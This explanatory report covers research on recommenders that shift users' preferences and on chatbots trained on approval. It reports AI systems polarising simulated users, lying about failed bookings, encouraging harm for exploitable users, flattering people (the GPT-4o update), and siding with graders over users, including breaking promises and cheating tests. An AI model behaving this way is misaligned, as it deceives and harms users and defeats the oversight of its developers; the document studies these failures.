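Neither loop requires an agent that plans ahead. An agent gains from changing its user only if the changed user brings in more reward later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why this might happen. The service may have more content for some tastes than for others, people with strong tastes may click more than people with weak ones, and some people's choices are easier to predict. A video app with 10,000 football clips and 50 pottery clips would gain if a potter came to prefer football, even if the potter didn't benefit from the change.

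### A user with two sets of preferences

The usual mathematical model of a learning agent has one fixed reward function, so it cannot describe a user whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this model by placing the user in a "cognitive state", which covers the tastes, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge the agent's actions. Each state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the user from one state to another. The model also records how a person in one state would judge what happens to them in another, so it can represent someone who objects today to being turned into a person who would not object.

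Their main example is a user called Bob. At each step, the agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the agent stops. In his natural state, Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

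A recommender that counts clicks as they happen scores each action by Bob's judgement at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The agent's first push toward conspiracy theories gets a reward of −100, because Bob still has his natural preferences. Every later push gets +100, because Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by then.

| Steps | Total reward for doing nothing | Total reward for pushing at every step |
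|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) changes how the user's preferences develop, compared with the agent doing nothing. Real-time reward creates this incentive here for any horizon of three steps or more, because pushing the user's preferences then earns more reward than not pushing.

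Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum makes sense only if the two Bobs' numbers are on a common scale, which is as hard to establish for two states of one person as it is for two people. Without a common scale, the fact that 800 is more than 100 doesn't show that Bob is better off. Each Bob could also exaggerate his numbers. Natural Bob could block the change by rating the first push at −10,000, and the conspiracy theorist could respond with a larger number of his own.

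### Long horizons and short ones

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which the user has two possible reward functions and the agent can predictably and permanently switch the user from one to the other. They prove that every optimal policy makes the switch, given a long enough horizon, if switching lets the agent earn a higher average real-time reward per step, indefinitely, than it ever could by leaving the user alone.

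An agent can gain by changing what the user wants because it takes the loss once and receives the gain at every later step. If changing a user's preferences loses the agent the equivalent of 50 clicks and then brings in an extra tenth of a click per recommendation, the agent recovers the loss after 500 recommendations.

The theorem guarantees that such a horizon exists, but it may be longer than any real system uses. The theorem also adds up rewards without discounting them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra tenth of a click is worth at most 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9 clicks, which never makes up for the 50 clicks lost to the conversion. Whether the agent gains therefore depends heavily on how far ahead its operator makes it plan.

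Keeping horizons short does not always solve the problem, and Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as a counterexample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader brings in 2 for a solid news story and 3 for clickbait. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader brings in 0.5 for news and 0 for clickbait. A news story restores their trust.

An agent that looks only one item ahead shows clickbait when the reader is trusting, news when the reader is disillusioned, and then clickbait again. It earns an average of 1.75 per item, less than the 2 it would earn by showing only news, and it misleads the reader every other time. An agent that looks two items ahead compares news followed by clickbait (2 + 3 = 5) with clickbait followed by news (3 + 0.5 = 3.5), and shows the news. If it replans after each item, it chooses news every time.

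YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues this worked. But a longer horizon also lets an agent learn slower strategies. Building a compulsive habit in a user takes many visits, so an agent that looks one step ahead cannot learn to do it on purpose, while an agent that looks a year ahead might. An operator that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore end up with compulsive use, which is a worse problem.

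### Recommenders that learned to shift simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a strategy in a small simulated political news feed. The agent makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. The agent is not given this rule. It uses Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action will eventually bring.

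With left-wing users, the trained agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles while it identified the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not respond to this strategy, and the agent showed them centrist articles. The agent behaved the same way with users whose profiles it had not been trained on.

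Each time the agent shows the strong-left user a right-wing article, it loses 0.3 expected clicks. If doing so made the user 2 percentage points more likely to click each later left-wing article (a figure chosen for illustration), the agent would gain expected clicks overall whenever more than 15 recommendations remained.

However, the polarising strategy earned little more reward than a cruder program that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a nearly harmless one earned almost as much. The result can also be read as encouraging, because an operator in a case like this could rule out the polarising strategy and lose very little reward.

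The result also depends on the assumption that articles from the other side polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which this happened, but in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where some feeds added news from varied political sources, polarisation fell slightly on average. The simulated agent's strategy would fail on users who reacted that way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent was supposed to look ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an agent can behave as if it looks ahead even when its designers meant it to consider only the present. In the paper's simplest test, the agent chooses in each round between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so an agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and agents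 trained in the ordinary way did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the agents began to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves by the time they were compared, so they survived. An engineer who uses this method to tune a recommender may lengthen its effective horizon without changing the reward. Even a plain Q-learner with no population and a discount factor of zero kept cooperating in three runs out of five. Because its current choice usually matched its previous one, it attributed the benefits of its earlier cooperation to its current choice.

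Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is that the training method increased it, and this held only for the more capable recommenders. Below about 60% accuracy, there was less drift with population-based training than with ordinary training.

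One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing its users goes to another learner. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Have deployed systems done this?

The simulations show that when changing users increases reward, common training methods can produce a system that changes them. To show that a real recommender has done so, a researcher would need evidence that users changed in a lasting way, that the ranking caused the change, and that the system ranks as it does because changed users bring in more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise version of the last condition, in which an algorithm exploits user tampering if it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

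Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is decent evidence for the first two conditions, since the ranked feed changed both people's opinions and whom they followed. But X's published formulas score a post only by the reactions predicted for that one showing, so the change in opinion was more likely a side effect of showing people activists' posts because they attract reactions.

The evidence for filter bubbles is weaker than many people assume. Burr and colleagues cite a 2015 study, done with Facebook, which found that the news feed only slightly reduced how much people saw from the other political side, and that their choice of friends reduced it more. The null results of the 2020 experiments with Meta also count against a strong effect.

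Some recent results even point away from a bubble. Epstein and colleagues found that X promotes posts that fit users' values poorly. Milli and colleagues found that timelines of tweets users said they wanted left out political opponents more than the engagement-based feed did, so a feed that served users' stated wishes might put them in more of a bubble.

No one has shown that chatbots transform their users' politics, either. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant had almost no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' open conversations did have an effect, but most of it faded.

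These null results deserve weight, but the experiments lasted weeks or months, so they would not detect a slow drift over ten years. Experiments that only removed a ranked feed could also miss changes the feed had already caused, as Gauthier and colleagues warned.

In 2018, Burr and colleagues thought the evidence on compulsive use was insufficient. They point out that some interfaces resemble gambling machines, since pulling down to refresh a feed only sometimes produces a notification. But the study they cite as positive evidence of disordered Facebook use covered only college students and borrowed its criteria from substance dependence, and several reviews had found no conclusive support for social media addiction. They also cite data gathered by Time Well Spent, a campaign, and Moment, an app for tracking phone use, in which users spent 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64% regretted their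 use. But people can regret their use without being addicted, and those who install an app to track their phone use are probably more worried about it than most.

The *Digital Addiction* experiment is more informative, because it found that use is partly habit, so use today affects later use. An agent with a long horizon could gain from that. Suppose each extra minute today leads to 0.3 extra minutes tomorrow, 0.09 the day after, and so on. An extra minute is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 minutes, to an agent that counts the whole future, and 1 minute to an agent that counts only today. The experiment measured people's habits but did not examine whether any recommender had learned to build them.

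Nobody outside the companies has tested the remaining condition, that a system ranks as it does because users whose preferences have changed yield more reward. YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, a method that could produce such a system. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study noted that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured, and their 2024 paper still treats it as an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Experiments since then have shown more about how users change but very little about what the systems have learned. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires comparing two training processes, one of them in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences, and outside researchers using browser extensions can't run either process.

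### Whose preferences should judge?

To avoid the problem, a designer has to decide which version of the user the agent should please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and, for each one, find a case where it goes wrong.

| Objective | Rule | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user judges each step as they are at that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The user as they are at the end judges every step | Does the same even with a horizon of one step, since only the converted Bob gets to judge |
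| Initial | The user as they were at the start judges every step | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist for good if he starts as one |
| Natural | The user as they would have been without the agent judges | Talks a man into a life he will hate |
| Constrained | Real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the agent | Rules out helpful influence, and often allows only inaction |
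| Short-horizon | Only the next step counts | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One reward function, which the designers consider correct, judges everything | Someone must pick it, and it can still lead to the life he will hate |
| Unanimous | The agent acts only if every version of the user does at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

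An agent that judges outcomes by the user's initial preferences can still gain by changing what the user wants, even though it ignores all later preferences. To give the original Derek what he wanted, the agent has to make him a poet, which turns him into someone who rates each further step of his life at −10. The agent keeps him at it anyway. Judging by natural preferences leads to the same result, because without the agent Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

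An agent that keeps serving a user's initial preferences can also trap the user in them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie likes when he first signs up. If he believes in an unhealthy way of thinking at that point, the chatbot will keep encouraging it after he might have begun to question it. Retraining the chatbot on his latest preferences may not help, because if it has kept him thinking that way, he will tend to ask for more of the same.

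The case for using final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight, but using them can also reward an assistant for changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. It may be easier for an assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her. Alice then ends up eating badly but content. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, but the objective counts only her final preferences.

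### Penalising the change, or leaving it out of the sum

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried a compromise in which the agent was rewarded for engagement but penalised for moving users' preferences far from what they would otherwise have been. They first trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how preferences would develop under an undeployed recommender. They then scored each recommended item against the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The penalised agent maximised the sum of the three scores.

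They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if they developed certain tastes. The table gives the average total scores for agents trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how the users change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
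| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon agent without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users' preferences to one spot, where they chose things their former selves would have valued at about zero or less. Even the short-horizon agent moved them in that direction. The penalty prevented most of this shift. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30% of what the unpenalised long-horizon agent got. Compared with the short-horizon agent, the loss is under 8%.

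The penalty also worked when the agent trained on the learned model of users instead of the true one. However, the learned model overrated the worst agent, the unpenalised one trained on it, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the agents correctly, which is enough for choosing between them but not for certifying that one is safe.

The weak point is the idea of natural preferences. A random feed is a strange baseline for what is natural. Someone who comes to love jazz through good recommendations has departed from that baseline, as has someone who comes to love conspiracy theories, so the penalty treats both changes as suspect. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they want the method to be cautious about any change they have not listed as safe.

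Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead have the agent ignore any gain from changing what the user wants. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. When the agent calculates how much reward an action will bring, it must assume that the delicate part will turn out as it would have under some default action.

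Suppose story A has a 30% chance of a click today and shifts the reader's tastes so that tomorrow's chance is 60%. Story B has a 35% chance today and leaves tomorrow's at 40%. An ordinary agent that plans ahead calculates 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 for A and 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 for B, so it shows A. Farquhar and colleagues' agent has to use 40% for tomorrow in both sums. It gets 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, so it shows B.

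This agent gains nothing by changing the reader, but it could still do so by accident. If story A had a 36% chance of a click today, the agent would choose it for that reason alone, and the reader's tastes would still shift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think critically while others try to sway them in different directions. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, and note that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper does not seem to meet the condition. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives to include side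 effects as well as deliberate strategies.

The method also needs to know what the reader's tastes would have been. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally cannot establish this beyond the effects of a single step, so the agent has to rely on a model. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the practical difficulty with such proposals, which is that the clicks look the same whether a user takes up politics of their own accord or the recommender caused the new interest. A good recommender should notice the interest and adapt to it in the first case but should not profit from it in the second.

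### Would every version of the user approve?

The last objective Carroll and colleagues list is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the user that the agent could bring about would expect to do at least as well under that policy as if the agent did nothing. If several policies qualify, the agent must not choose one when another would be better for some version and worse for none. This permits influence that every version of the user can welcome, such as teaching a willing student, without requiring a definition of good influence.

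But unanimity is rare. Any push is worse than inaction for natural Bob, so the agent correctly leaves him alone. It must also leave him alone if he is already a conspiracy theorist for other reasons, even when gentle discouragement might help, because the conspiracy theorist can veto it. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples, this objective amounts to doing nothing or serving the default feed.

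They conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that looks wrong or are too cautious to be practical. Another example suggests that a ninth formula of the same kind would do no better. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike.

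This is a strong argument against finding the answer in the mathematics of preferences, but it doesn't rule out giving the agent more information, such as what people want to want. Diana may wish she were someone who enjoyed exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Franklin and colleagues (2022) have discussed such preferences about preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express them directly, and suggest letting users judge the change from one state to another as well as the actions within each. With that addition, Bob's and Diana's cases would no longer be identical.

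But the agent may be able to change these preferences too. A newly converted Bob could be sincerely grateful for his conversion, and his gratitude would then count as approval. To prevent this, the agent could consult only what Bob said before it had any influence over him. That would protect Bob, but the same rule would hold Charlie to the opinions he had when he signed up for therapy.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But a friend usually knows whether Diana asked for a push last week and whether Bob's new beliefs are true, while a recommender that has only click data lacks this information.

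## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

A thumbs-up records only how an answer seemed when the user rated it, though it looks like better evidence than a click because the user has read the answer first. A customer falsely told that a flight is booked will be pleased until they reach the airport, and someone wrongly told that they were right in a quarrel may never find out otherwise. Ratings are therefore gameable feedback, meaning that a chatbot can raise them by harmful means, such as flattering or deceiving users. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted.

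### Training on simulated users

Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on their users' ratings. The ratings cost nothing, they keep arriving, and satisfied users tend to use the product more. In an early controlled test of what such training does, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. The researchers trained it to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version. They did this in four settings:

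- **Therapy talk:** The user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gives a good rating if the chatbot supports giving in to it.
- **Booking:** The user asks for a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions the error.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who go ahead enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
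- **Politics:** The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion, and likes answers that agree with it.

The original model often agreed with users' politics and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged drug use, violence and theft, and endorsed even extreme political views. When a booking failed, it reported success, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of smoking and similar choices. This setting resembles an influence incentive because the chatbot gains by changing what the user decides.

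Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users gave gameable feedback. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify the exploitable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

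Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, while one that tailors its answers to each user gets 100. Training favours the second chatbot, and an operator who watches average satisfaction will see it rise from 98% to 100%.

A chatbot can tailor its answers in this way only if it has information about the person rating them. It usually has none about a paid rater comparing two answers to someone else's question, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which makes their ratings easier to exploit.

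### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was reliably best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Customers who are talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking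 tool failed, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores often changed little even when every simulated user was exploitable, and did not change at all when only 2% were. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. The tests used general questions, whereas the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users in certain situations.

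The model's written reasoning was no better a safeguard. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, even though the training had never rewarded any reasoning.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. It shows how such ratings affect a model during training, but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The models were also small by commercial standards, though the effect appeared again in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the first. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions.

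### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

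OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

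A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.8, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.82. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.80.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the episode was not a controlled experiment. The same update also changed the model's memory features and the freshness of its data, and OpenAI had used thumbs-up data in some form before. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from training on ratings.

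The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but its results were based partly on thumbs-up ratings and usage, which cannot show that a model has become too eager for approval. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

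OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. In its first account, it had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities.

### What does flattery do to people?

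Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the models took the user's side in 51% of them.

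They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined a dispute in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism in the first imagined-dispute experiment and the real-conflict experiment.

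| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the source again | +13% | +13% |

People who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

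In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those told that a human had written it, but it influenced them no less. The effect on people's judgement was larger among those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

One weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had only one side's account, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one exchange, so they do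 not show whether anyone's friendships suffered.

The ratings matter most for training, because any developer who collected them would conclude that the flattering chatbot was the better product and be tempted to train the next version to be more like it.

### Where does the agreement come from?

One explanation for sycophancy is that human raters reward agreement, which trains the chatbot to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this and two other possible causes at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count an answer as sycophantic only if it agrees with the user when it should have corrected or questioned them, because agreeing with a user who is right is good service.

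The table covers three public datasets in which people chose between two answers. It shows how often they preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Real users of an open website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
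| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation is too simple.

However, when users of Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. Among the annotators in Community Alignment, the difference was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters were rating answers in their own conversations, as people do when they press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT. Its data are therefore the closest of the three to user approval, and its results on personal matters match those of Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

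Training can also amplify a weak preference. When crowdworkers did not choose a tie, they preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. A reward model that fitted this result using agreement alone would add about 0.35 to the score of an agreeable answer, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.35) is about 0.59. The chatbot could then learn to agree in every answer, except where agreeing lowered the score for other qualities by more than 0.35.

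Many developers now replace human raters with language models, which need written criteria for judging responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model with criteria that either stressed or played down these values. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so kind-sounding criteria can cause flattery but do not always do so.

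Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. The questions were artificial and each model gave only one answer, so the figure may not match everyday use. Still, the result suggests that the personalisation OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode could make sycophancy worse. A user's stated wish for blunt answers may help a chatbot serve them, but a description of their opinions lets it infer what they would like to hear.

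### Siding with the grader

When an automated grader sets the reward, as when code must pass a test, the model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, even when the user or the developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to help the user behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

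Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each of them prefers. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers did not use the simpler method of stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test.

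They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed much less between versions. The additional training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

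Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was either the most honest or the least honest in the table, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

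These four versions of o3 came from a single training run and had received no safety training. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the grader in the documents was a program that scored code. The study is therefore not direct evidence about thumbs-up training, but it does describe a different danger from flattery. A sycophantic chatbot at least considers the user, if only to please them, while a reward-seeking one does so only when it affects the grader's score. If a developer replaced user ratings with a stricter automated grader, the model might stop flattering users but still ignore what they want wherever the grader doesn't check for it.

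Reward-seeking also makes good test results harder to trust. In some transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model chose what users wanted because it inferred that graders would reward that choice. A model could pass a sycophancy test in the same way.

### How do recent models behave?

There is no single figure for how sycophantic today's chatbots are, because researchers measure different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five methods of measuring sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, such as telling the model about an invented user's background or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the evaluations they reviewed examined whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' 51% is the share of users whom a model supported against a forum's verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count failures to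 challenge a doubtful claim, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The effect of user profiles in the October 2026 tests nevertheless suggests that developers have not solved the problem. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that recent models take account of their graders, from two system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic published in 2026. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

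They also cite METR, an independent evaluator, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same system. These findings concern technical tasks more than personal advice. A model that exploits a coding test does not necessarily flatter its users, though in both cases the model does what its evaluator rewards.

### Satisfied now, worse off later

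Even a user who rates every answer honestly can judge only what they have seen so far. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on these immediate judgements and neglect how months of use affect people. Reassurance feels good but may leave someone less able to handle a conflict, and a student is pleased with an essay the chatbot wrote but has learned nothing from it. The paper reviews earlier research on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, including a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive at first when they used AI but gradually lost expertise.

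Long-term effects are hard to turn into a training signal, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe as a problem of assigning credit. If someone has thirty conversations with a chatbot in a month and their marriage improves or worsens over that time, the outcome doesn't show which conversation was responsible, or whether any of them was. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to one answer, so training relies on it even though it measures something less important.

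Recommender companies had the same problem and began to reward return visits as well as clicks. Denton and colleagues point out that this mostly replaced one measure of use with another. Return visits are an even weaker guide for chatbots, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. They would be choosing deliberately, but with a mistaken view of the chatbot's quality. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could fail for the same reason if the company measures satisfaction by whether people keep using ChatGPT.

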